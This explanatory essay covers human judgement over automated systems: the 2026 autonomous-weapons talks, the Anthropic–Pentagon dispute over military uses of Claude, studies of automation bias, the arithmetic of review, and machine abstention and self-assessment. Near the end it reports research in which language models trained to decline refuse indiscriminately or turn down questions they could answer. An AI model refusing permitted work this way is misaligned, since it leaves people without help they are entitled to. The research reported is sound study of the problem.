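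The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the chair, Robert in den Bosch, told delegates that the report requires human judgement and control to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict, and describes how people exercise them. It also requires people to be able to understand a weapon's use and its expected effects in different circumstances.

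Shortly before the adoption, according to another United Nations transcript, Türkiye's delegate said that the text's references to control and human judgement created no new legal standard and did not require constant, direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. If other states read the text the same way, it adds little to the American policy.

The experts had more success in describing which weapons they meant. The chair explained that the description covers a weapon if the people planning or carrying out the attack name only a class of targets and the weapon determines which members of that class to attack. It doesn't cover a weapon if those people have picked a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation. This is close to the distinction between the kill box and the line of tanks, and it means that whether a weapon fits the description depends on what the humans decided.

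Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that after Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes, the group removed references to ethical considerations, design and development, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability from the final version. A strict reader might infer some of this content from the remaining text, since it's difficult to see how anyone could understand the anticipated effects of an unpredictable weapon. But a government that wanted to use a poorly understood weapon would now have fewer explicit terms to argue against.

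The Red Cross wants a treaty with firmer rules. The treaty would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and restrict the rest, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports. The ban on targeting people deliberately leaves commanders nothing to judge, since it would apply even in a desert where the only people were enemy fighters. Deciding whether a weapon is too unpredictable would still take judgement. If the ban on targeting people is meant to protect dignity, it draws an odd line, because a weapon that targets tanks could kill the four soldiers inside one, but would not be allowed to target the same soldiers walking beside the road.

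### Judging before the attack or during it

In 2025 the chair of the expert group asked governments whether people could exercise judgement and control before a weapon selects its target, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. The Dutch government had earlier said they could, arguing that commanders exercise meaningful control in the "wider loop" when they plan an attack. Article 36, by contrast, had originally asked for human control over each attack.

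There is a good case for the Dutch answer, because careful planners could put more judgement into a plan than a hurried operator could add later. A planning team can consult lawyers, study photographs for days and reject a weapon that tested poorly. An operator who has to approve a strike within seconds can do none of this. Amoroso and Tamburrini, who reject the Dutch approach, concede that supervision becomes an illusion if weapons act much faster than people can. They add that automation bias is worse when a person's only role is to override a machine's decisions. An enemy can also jam the radio link needed for an operator's approval.

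Engineers also make judgements when they design the weapon. Suppose they set it to fire only when it is at least 95% confident that a vehicle is a tank. They are deciding how much risk of hitting lorries and buses by mistake is acceptable, without knowing where commanders will use the weapon. The same setting might be acceptable in a desert where almost every vehicle is military but unacceptable on a road full of refugees, so a commander still has to decide whether it suits the place where she is sending the weapon.

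The objection to relying on plans is that they go out of date. Additional Protocol I requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one, or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. If nobody is watching, nobody can notice either problem, so the state still owes civilians this care but has left its soldiers no way to provide it. Amoroso and Tamburrini think planning can be enough for some fixed targets known in advance, but not for targets that turn up during the operation.

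Both sides have a point because they have different attacks in mind. When a missile reaches a bunker two minutes after launch, conditions are much the same as when its commander judged the attack. If a weapon has spent nine hours over a valley, conditions there may no longer match the ones the commander considered. People can shorten the search, choose an area that changes slowly, or keep an operator who can see the target and has time to think. If they can do none of these things, a good plan and thorough testing don't replace the human judgement that is missing when the weapon attacks.

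Approving each attack individually is better suited to towns, where things change quickly, but only if the person approving it actually assesses the attack. A three-second approval slows the army down and gives civilians almost no extra protection.

### What states agreed in November 2026

States that wanted a treaty had high hopes for the CCW's review conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. On 29 October, 163 countries had voted at the United Nations for a resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other countries proposed talks on a legally binding agreement. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes a slower plan from Peru's ambassador: 15 days of negotiation in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028.

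About 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which cites Reuters. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 supporters halfway through the week in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the CCW decides by consensus, so a single state can block what the majority supports.

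In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026), whose newsletter favours a treaty, describes how the text changed during the last night of talks. Supporters first gave up the words "legally binding protocol" and accepted an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". Under a draft from about two in the morning, states would negotiate an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, the text no longer contained either phrase, and the states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

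The experts now have two years to develop this instrument and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol. Anews reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the United Nations' head of disarmament, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible, while the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. The conference's president told reporters the work would clarify which weapons the law can prohibit and which it can only regulate, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

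The governments had explained their positions in September. The United Nations transcript shows that they disagreed less about human control than about who should define it. Russia called human control important for complying with the law, but wanted each state to choose the forms and methods of that control. It saw no convincing reason for new restrictions and thought autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war. Austria said humans must always remain in control and warned that many different national interpretations could undermine the law. Britain wanted to preserve the consensus and continue within the CCW. China welcomed the experts' report and asked for a next step that everyone could accept.

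Russia's argument has some force, since an army knows its own weapons and may be unwilling to describe them to its enemies. But the civilians those weapons endanger usually live in another country and have no say in how much control the army considers enough.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute about the same kind of authority broke out within the United States in early 2026. Anthropic supplied its AI model Claude to the American armed forces under terms that excluded mass surveillance of people in the United States and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop the exclusions. At the end of February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a risk to the military's supply chain.

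Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepted in a public statement that military decisions belong to the government, not private companies, and that fully autonomous weapons might one day be important for defence. But he argued that current models were not reliable enough to run them, and said the company would not knowingly supply a product that put soldiers and civilians at risk. He objected to mass surveillance for different reasons. A model might do that job very well, but he thought mass surveillance was incompatible with democratic values and that the law had not caught up with what AI makes possible.

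The government argued that a contractor should not have a veto over lawful military operations. Officials said that they did not intend to use the model for mass surveillance or for weapons without human involvement, and that the law and the department's policies already dealt with both. They didn't want to need a company's permission in an emergency, or to depend on a supplier that might interpret its terms differently than they did.

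Anthropic and the armed forces each know things about reliability that the other doesn't. Anthropic knows how its model was trained and where it fails in tests. The armed forces know the missions, the other equipment and the enemy, and may be unable to share much of this with a supplier. A company's warning that a model is unfit for a task is therefore strong evidence, but it can't cover every use an army might find, and an army could run its own tests. The question about surveillance is what the government ought to do with a model that works. Voters can remove a government but not a chief executive, which is a good reason for the government to decide. But citizens also need protection from their government, and a company is normally free to refuse to sell something for a purpose it considers wrong.

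Nobody seriously disputed the government's right to buy another model. In March Anthropic filed lawsuits over the further penalties. On 26 March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the ban and the designation, and found that the government had probably punished the company for its public criticism. In April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case. Both rulings were interim and concerned retaliation and procurement powers, and neither court decided who may judge what a model is fit for. The EU's AI Act would not have helped, because it does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes.

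Whoever makes the final decision will still have to interpret the wording of the limits. Under "any lawful purpose", the department's lawyers have to decide whether a planned attack is proportionate. The term "fully autonomous weapons" is also unclear in some cases. If a model picks the targets and a soldier approves each one within seconds, the weapon isn't fully autonomous, so Anthropic's exclusion might allow it. Yet that soldier would have hardly more control than the soldier who fires whenever the lamp comes on.

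## Do people notice when a system is beyond its limits?

Giving a doctor, recruiter or soldier the final say protects other people only if she notices when the system is wrong. Researchers have run hundreds of experiments on how people work with AI. People usually do better with a system's help than without it, but they also follow a lot of wrong advice and often misjudge where a system will fail.

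### Learning where a system fails

Anyone who works with a system for a while forms a sense of when to trust it. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) use the term "error boundary" for the line between the cases a system gets right and those it gets wrong. In their experiments, participants used a system's advice to make simple decisions, such as whether a product was defective. They learned the boundary more easily if it was simple and if the system failed every time the same conditions arose.

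A doctor would probably notice within a few shifts if an AI tool misread every bedside X-ray, but she might never see the pattern if it misread about half of the bedside X-rays of patients over 70 who had a certain implant.

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) deals with how to update a system without invalidating what its users have learned about it. A new version may make fewer mistakes overall but get some cases wrong that the old one got right. A doctor who has learned to trust the system on those cases will keep trusting it.

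Chatbots are harder to learn about because people use them for so many tasks. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied how people generalise from one answer to another. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 kinds of task.

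For most random pairs of questions, nobody changed their estimate, but when people did generalise, it was in fairly predictable ways. They tended to treat the model like a person, who can usually do easy sums if she can do economics. Llama-2, a model from 2023, didn't fit this expectation. It answered a question about household saving correctly and then got basic arithmetic wrong. It also kept track of which players had swapped positions in one football puzzle but failed on another that was almost identical.

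Vafa and colleagues then scored eight models on how well their abilities matched people's expectations. Suppose *b* is a person's confidence, from 0 to 1, that the model will answer a question correctly. The score is *b* if the model gets it right and α(1 − *b*) if it gets it wrong, and the researchers rescaled the average to lie between 0 and 1. A user relies on the model only if *b* is at least α/(1 + α), so a larger α represents a more cautious user. The threshold is 50% confidence when α = 1 and 99% when α = 99.

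GPT-4 scored best of the eight models at 50% and worst at 99%, though the gap at 99% was small (0.379, against 0.392 for the best model). Its correct answers led people to expect too much of it elsewhere, which matters most when mistakes are serious. But the researchers estimated people's confidence with a program trained on the survey, and did not watch anyone decide whether to use GPT-4.

### The consultants' mistake

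*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* describes an experiment with 758 consultants from Boston Consulting Group, some of whom used GPT-4 on a task beyond its ability. About half of the consultants worked instead on tasks that GPT-4 could do well, such as proposing a new shoe, and those with access to it worked faster and produced better answers.

The other 373 had to advise a company on which of its brands had the most potential for growth. They received a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with people at the company. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interviews contained details that changed the answer, and GPT-4 tended to answer wrongly unless a person guided it. Without AI, 84% of the consultants chose the right brand, compared with 71% of those given GPT-4 and 60% of those given both GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts.

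The consultants with AI also spent less time on the task. They took about 31 minutes without the introduction and 26 with it, while those without AI took 38. Graders who didn't know the right answer found the AI-assisted recommendations more coherent and persuasive, even the wrong ones. A manager who had to approve the recommendations might therefore have found these mistakes harder to spot.

This was a single task, which the researchers designed so that the model would struggle. Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute (2026) notes that the study appeared in a journal in March 2026, but the consultants used a version of GPT-4 from April 2023. A current model might well choose the right brand. But better models don't necessarily make limits easier to find, because people see fewer mistakes to learn from.

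### Studies with newer systems

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested how people react to mistakes on easy tasks. In the study, 577 American adults saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram. The tool failed one, three or five times, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on further diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success.

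The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Where the errors occurred made no significant difference, although the researchers had expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more. The experiment measured how much people trusted the tool overall, so it doesn't show whether they could tell which diagrams the tool would get wrong.

The bids also fell less than the tool's record might justify. A chance at 50 cents is worth 45 cents on average if the tool fails one time in ten, and 25 cents if it fails half the time. The bids dropped by only 6 cents, compared with that 20-cent difference. However, participants had to write their own prompts, and may have doubted their own ability as well as the tool's.

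People can also notice a mistake and do nothing about it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct assessments. Yet they revised their own ratings only slightly more often after a planted error (21% of the time) than after a correct assessment (17%).

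The results were better in a study of default judgments, which courts issue against people who don't respond to a lawsuit. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports that reviewers accepted some of the AI's mistakes but caught most of them. Without the AI's help, the reviewers were less accurate than the AI on every legal requirement they checked. With it, the AI's correct advice raised their accuracy more than its mistakes lowered it, and they did better than the AI alone on most requirements.

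A court's requirements may be easier to check than the quality of a lesson, since a reviewer can often look for a particular document or date. If so, oversight is likely to work better where the reviewer can verify an answer without redoing the whole task.

### Are people and AI better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, since a single experiment can mislead. To put experiments that measured different things on the same scale, it used Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two groups' average results divided by how much results vary within the groups.

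On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.23). The combination did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the person (*g* = −0.54), but did better than either alone when the person was better (*g* = 0.46).

In one set of experiments in the analysis, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time on their own, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI. If they are right, oversight works worst where a system outperforms an organisation's staff, which is also where the organisation has most reason to buy it.

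In October 2026 the same researchers published an update limited to generative AI, which produces text or images. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, cover 420 papers and find much the same pattern. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples by hand.

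These averages aren't enough to decide whether a hospital should keep its doctors. Most experiments use the kind of cases the system was built for, so they provide little evidence about patients outside its limits, for whom a doctor may be most useful. An organisation may also need a person for legal or ethical reasons, in which case the relevant comparison is between people with AI and people without it.

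### Wrong advice in medicine

*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The suggestion was deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

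Experience helped, but even the experts misjudged most of the cases where the suggestion was wrong. The same problem may arise with human advice. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made doctors less accurate whichever label it had.

Trials in which the AI's errors were less artificial have found much less harm. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with AI, and the AI was wrong in 120 of them. Accuracy fell in 32 cases after the pathologists saw the AI's answer, and 12 of these met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. Accuracy improved more often than it fell. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) also found automation bias among pathologists,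 but in its purest form it occurred only about 7% of the time.

The results differ partly because the studies measured different things. Dratsch and colleagues counted all the wrong ratings that followed wrong advice, while the pathology studies measured errors that the advice had caused. The lung system also made few mistakes, so even a pathologist who always followed its advice would rarely have gone wrong. Neither result shows what would happen if a hospital's system suddenly started failing on a new kind of patient.

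*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises several trials of doctors using language models. In one, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second, but they did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

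### Taking back the wheel

A driver may have only seconds to decide whether to take over from an automated car. *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang et al., 2019) reviewed 129 studies and found that drivers took a little under three seconds on average. Averages in individual experiments ranged from less than one second to almost 20. Drivers were slower when holding a phone or another device.

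An average like this can hide the people who need the most time. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 people in a driving simulator to take over when there was no emergency. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. At 95 km/h, a car would travel about 50 metres before the fastest driver took over, and almost 700 metres before the slowest did.

A driver with her hands on the wheel may still not have proper control. *Transition to Manual* (Merat et al., 2014) found that drivers' steering could take 35 to 40 seconds to settle after they took over from automation.

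The cars in these studies all prompted their drivers to take over. If a car doesn't detect that it has reached its limits, the driver has to notice without a prompt. The employee in the Uber test car got a warning only 0.2 seconds before the crash, too late for even the fastest driver in the studies to respond.

### The arithmetic of oversight

A reviewer can correct many of a system's errors and still make the results worse. Suppose a system decides 10,000 cases and gets 5% of them wrong, which is 500 errors. The reviewer corrects 40% of the errors, leaving 300, but she also overturns 3% of the 9,500 right answers, which adds 285 new errors. The total is now 585 errors, or 5.85% of cases.

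More generally, let *e* be the system's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that she corrects, and *f* the share of its right answers that she overturns. The error rate after review is:

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Review reduces errors only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*. In this example, she would have to overturn fewer than about 2.1% of the right answers. The reviewer must be more careful when the system is more accurate. If the system's error rate were 1%, she would have to overturn fewer than about 0.4% of the right answers.

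The experts who checked the assessments of teaching videos disagreed with 44% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. If reviewers with those rates overturned every assessment they disagreed with, they would raise a 5% error rate to 12.3%. They would reduce errors only if the system was wrong more than about 18.5% of the time.

But a system will probably be wrong more often outside its limits. Suppose the X-ray tool gets 30% of bedside pictures wrong. A doctor who corrects 40% of its errors and overturns 3% of its right answers would reduce the error rate to about 20%. So the same doctor could increase errors among ordinary patients and still reduce them among bedridden ones, as long as she is equally good at spotting the tool's errors in both groups.

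The formula also treats all errors as equally bad. If the 200 errors she corrected were missed cases of pneumonia, and the 285 she added only moved healthy patients up the queue, a hospital might reasonably prefer the higher error rate. Someone has to decide how much worse one kind of mistake is than the other before anyone can say whether the review is worth having.

### Green's case against oversight rules

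Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. He examined 41 policy documents, including laws, proposals and guidance. Some restrict decisions made entirely by machines. Others require that officials keep the discretion to overrule the machine. The most demanding call for "meaningful" oversight by people who understand the system and don't rely on it too much.

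He argues that most of the evidence shows people can't reliably do this work. Police in London, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct about three times as often as they actually were. American judges often depart from software that recommends whom to release before trial, but frequently to detain people it recommended releasing. They also tend to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

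If oversight doesn't work, a rule that requires it leaves the danger in place while making the system look safe enough to use. Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS scores in sentencing if they also used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that scores can only improve sentences by changing some of them, so there is no reason to use scores if they aren't allowed to change any.

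Oversight rules can also shift blame onto people with little power. After a facial recognition system led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief blamed sloppy investigators, though he himself said the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the chief and the companies that supplied the system were more responsible than the officers, who had not chosen to use it.

His remedy is to put the burden of proof on government agencies. Before using an algorithm for an important decision, an agency would have to justify its use in writing. It would consider whether some uses should be banned, how much individual discretion the decision needs, and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the agency planned to rely on human oversight, it would need evidence that the oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not go ahead without approval.

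Under this scheme, people alone would make decisions that need a lot of discretion when the algorithm is untrustworthy. A trustworthy algorithm could make most decisions that need little discretion. For cases in between, an agency could have people and the algorithm decide together if research showed that this helped.

Green's evidence doesn't show that oversight always fails. He mentions a study in which child welfare workers in Pennsylvania overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and the later study of default judgments also found that people caught most mistakes. The judges' decisions are also hard to evaluate, because a judge who detains someone may have considered something the score leaves out, and deciding whether she was wrong requires a view about how much risk to accept.

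But his remedy holds even if oversight sometimes works, because it only requires an agency to check whether its own overseers help. That seems fair to ask of anyone who presents them as a safeguard. The remedy does move much of the judgement about limits to before the system is in use, when nobody can foresee a case like the new implant.

### Can organisations make oversight work?

Overseers might do better if organisations trained them properly. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a study in which people played a war game with an AI that researchers had given hidden weaknesses. One version stopped attacking if an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Players who understood this could lure the enemy elsewhere and keep using the AI.

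This is good evidence for teaching people about a particular weakness, but someone has to discover the weakness first. The evidence for general training is weaker. Green cites research in which automation bias persisted after training and after explicit instructions to check the system. The consultants who had GPT-4 and an introduction to prompting did worse than those who had GPT-4 alone, although the difference could be due to chance.

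Giving people more time may help. *Stuck on Suggestions* found that time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent among pathologists, but seemed to make it more severe. The study had few cases to compare, so it could have missed an effect on frequency. In a trial summarised in *AI Consilium*, doctors with GPT-4 managed patients' care better but took longer, so the extra time may have contributed to the improvement.

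People who have time to check an AI's output may still not correct it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of an AI. They were less likely to correct its mistakes if doing so took extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI. If an employer gives a recruiter ten minutes per candidate but makes her fill in a form each time she overrules the AI's score, she will probably make fewer corrections.

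Showing people an AI's explanations or confidence scores has a mixed record. The 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither made a significant difference to results. In their 2026 update, people gained more from AI that explained its answers, though other features of those experiments may have been responsible. *AI Consilium* also cites work by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not solve the problem.

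It may be better to show people the evidence without the system's conclusion. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested this on people fact-checking claims where the AI had low confidence. When the AI's judgement was right, people who saw only search results and the evidence it had found were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people without its help. When its judgement was wrong, seeing the evidence did not make people less accurate (64.0%, against 61.5%). Some displays that revealed more of the AI's reasoning or its answer helped people when the AI was right but misled them when it was wrong.

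An X-ray tool, for example, might highlight part of the lung without saying "pneumonia". Green cites evidence that people can also do better if they make a preliminary decision before they see the system's suggestion. Recruiters could do this before they see interview scores. Both approaches take more of the doctor's time, which reduces the savings that made the tool attractive.

Organisations could also give reviewers fewer but harder cases. Suppose the system that makes 500 errors in 10,000 cases passes 1,000 doubtful ones to a reviewer, including 300 of the errors. If she corrects 40% of those errors and overturns 3% of the right answers, she removes 120 errors and adds 21. The total number of errors falls to 401, whereas reviewing every case raised it to 585. She also has ten times as long for each case.

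People may do less well on hard cases. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 questions that an AI was unsure about. Seeing the AI's two leading answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the AI was right. When it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, which could have been chance. People also adopted its wrong answers more often than not. The researchers did not find this pattern when they split the questions into smaller tasks and hid the AI's answers.

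Even a perfect reviewer can't correct a case she never sees. In the example, 200 errors remain among the 9,000 cases the system did not pass on to her. If the X-ray tool's confidence is high for the man with the new implant, his X-ray will be among those 9,000 cases.

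## Could a machine judge its own limits?

An X-ray tool that reports high confidence in its reading for the man with the new implant has failed to flag a case that needed a doctor. Engineers are trying to make such failures rarer, and if they succeed, the case for human judgement gets weaker. People often fail to notice a system's mistakes, so a machine that reliably stopped at its limits might protect patients better than a doctor watching over it.

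How much people could delegate to a machine depends on what it has to judge. It might detect that an X-ray is unlike any in its training data, but be unable to tell whether a 17-year-old counts as an adult. Even if it could do both, it might have no right to decide how many missed cases of pneumonia a hospital should accept.

### Passing on the doubtful cases

The simplest method is abstention, in which the tool declines to answer and passes the case to a person. Most classifiers give each answer a number that engineers can treat as the tool's confidence. In selective prediction, the tool answers only if this number is above a threshold.

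Suppose the tool misreads 80 of 1,000 X-rays, or 8%. The hospital has it pass the 200 X-rays with its lowest confidence scores to a person. If these include 60 of the errors, 20 errors remain in the 800 that the tool reads alone, or 2.5%. If the hospital had picked 200 X-rays at random, they would have included only about 16 errors, and the tool would still misread about 8% of the rest.

Abstention therefore works only if the tool is less confident when it is wrong. Good calibration, which means being right 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence, doesn't guarantee this. A tool that reported 92% confidence for all these X-rays would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would be useless for choosing which to pass on.

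If the hospital also passed on the next 200 X-rays, and these held 10 errors, 10 errors would remain among the other 600, or about 1.7%. But the doctors would have twice as many X-rays to read, and would catch 10 errors in the second batch, compared with 60 in the first. Whoever sets the threshold decides how much of a doctor's time is worth spending to prevent an error.

### A guarantee on average

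A technique called conformal prediction gives a more formal promise. The tool outputs a set of possible diagnoses, and the set contains the true one with probability at least 1 − α, where α is the error rate the hospital will tolerate. For a 90% guarantee, α is 0.1, and the hospital could proceed as follows:

1. It collects 99 X-rays that played no part in training and whose diagnoses doctors have established.
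2. It gives each X-ray a score, which is higher the less confidence the tool had in the correct diagnosis.
3. It ranks the scores from lowest to highest and takes the 90th as a cut-off.
4. For a new patient, the tool works out the score that each possible diagnosis would have, and lists every diagnosis at or below the cut-off.

If the new patient is like the other 99, the score of his true diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, and if it is, the tool lists the diagnosis. A bad tool gets the same guarantee but has to list more diagnoses, which makes its sets less useful.

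"Like the other 99" means here that the old and new cases are exchangeable. *Conformal Inference for Experimental Attrition in Social Science Research* (2026) gives the standard definition: a series of cases is exchangeable if its joint probability distribution stays the same however we reorder it. Ninety-nine pictures from a fixed scanner followed by one from a bedside scanner are not exchangeable, because reordering them can change that distribution. The guarantee can therefore fail when a patient falls outside the conditions in which the hospital tested the tool.

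Even if the cases are exchangeable, the guarantee holds only on average. Suppose that, among 1,000 patients, the sets contain the true diagnosis for 760 of the 800 in one group (95%) and 140 of the 200 in another (70%). That is 900 patients in total, so the hospital's 90% guarantee is met, even though the sets miss the true diagnosis for 30% of the smaller group.

A guarantee for each patient would be better. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) note that exact guarantees of this kind are impossible without assumptions about how the data are distributed. For example, the hospital has no scores from patients like the man with the implant, so it can only be sure of including his diagnosis by listing every diagnosis.

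Guarantees for large groups are possible, according to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024). The hospital could collect bedside pictures and work out a separate cut-off for them, but someone would first have to think of treating them as a group. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) offers ways to measure how unevenly a guarantee holds, and describes such checks as missing from practical work.

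A hospital could also misuse the guarantee by letting the tool act alone whenever it lists a single diagnosis. Suppose the only possible answers are "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia", and the tool lists both for 500 of 1,000 patients. Those 500 lists always include the correct answer, because they exclude nothing. For 900 of the 1,000 lists to include it, only 400 of the other 500 need to. The tool could be wrong about one in five of the patients it handles alone.

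### Detecting unfamiliar pictures

Other software examines the image instead of the network's answer. Engineers record the network's internal representations of its training images, and the software measures how far a new image's representation is from them. If the distance is above a threshold, the software sends the image to a doctor.

Engineers can set such a detector's threshold so that it flags about 5% of ordinary X-rays, and this false-alarm rate should hold as long as ordinary X-rays stay the same. But they can't guarantee that it will catch any particular share of unfamiliar ones, because "unfamiliar" covers everything that isn't in the training data, and nobody can collect a fair sample of that. A detector that catches nearly every upside-down picture, and every picture of a foot, may still miss a new implant.

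Unfamiliar pictures aren't always the ones a tool gets wrong, either. The detector might flag a picture because of a new style of label in the corner, even though the tool reads the lungs correctly. It might miss the implant because it looks enough like an ordinary shadow. The detector can measure similarity, but it can't check whether its measure is the one that matters for diagnosis.

False alarms also use up the doctors' attention. If 2 patients in 1,000 had new implants and a detector with a 5% false alarm rate caught both, about 50 of its 52 alarms would be false, and a busy doctor might start dismissing them.

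### Do language models know what they can do?

People can ask a language model whether it will succeed at a task. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks before trying it. Every model was overconfident, but most did better than chance at telling the tasks they could solve from those they couldn't. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, though Anthropic's Claude models showed a trend of improvement.

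The researchers then offered each model nine tasks in a row, paying it a notional dollar for each success and fining it a dollar for each failure. The model could decline any task, and it saw how its earlier attempts had turned out. The researchers chose tasks that the model had an even chance of solving, so on average it would earn nothing by accepting them all and 50 cents per task with perfect judgement.

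Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the tasks, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and made almost nothing. The models that improved did so mainly by becoming more cautious, not by choosing tasks better. All the models made roughly sensible choices given their own estimates, but those estimates were too high.

On longer programming tasks, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Models that reason at length before answering did no better than the others. Newer models have since replaced the most recent ones tested, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the results may be out of date.

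Training can improve this kind of judgement. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) had small models try a set of maths and science problems five times each to find out which ones they could solve. They then trained the models to decide, before answering, whether to attempt a problem or hand it to a stronger system. Under reinforcement learning, a model got a reward of +1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one.

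The researchers scored the decisions from 0 to 1, giving equal weight to problems the model could solve and problems it couldn't. For one model, reinforcement learning raised the score from 0.51 to 0.80 in maths and from 0.42 to 0.64 in science, and the model still solved problems as well as before. Prompting alone did not produce reliable decisions. Training the same model to copy the correct decisions lowered its maths score to 0.41 and left it with about 13% of its original problem-solving ability in maths.

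Yang and colleagues also found that the skill carried over to some kinds of problem that weren't in the training. That is encouraging, because training can't include limits that nobody foresaw. But their standard was lenient. In maths, they counted a problem as within the model's ability if any of five attempts was right, so the model could be "correct" to attempt a problem it got wrong four times out of five. All the problems also had known answers, whereas a hospital often doesn't find out for weeks whether a diagnosis was right.

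Developers can't teach a model to judge its limits just by rewarding it for declining to answer. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026), which uses conformal prediction to decide when a model should decline, warns that too much reward for refusing makes models refuse indiscriminately. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) cites research in which models declined questions they could answer and confidently answered ones they couldn't.

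### Can people leave technical limits to the machine?

There is a good case for letting software decide when a system has reached its technical limits. Software can check every X-ray, including those taken overnight, and engineers can measure how often it is right. It only has to be better than the doctors who would otherwise do the checking. People may also be no better than machines at knowing their own limits. Barkan and colleagues cite a study by Cash and others in which language models predicted their own success at trivia and at interpreting drawings about as well as people did, or better.

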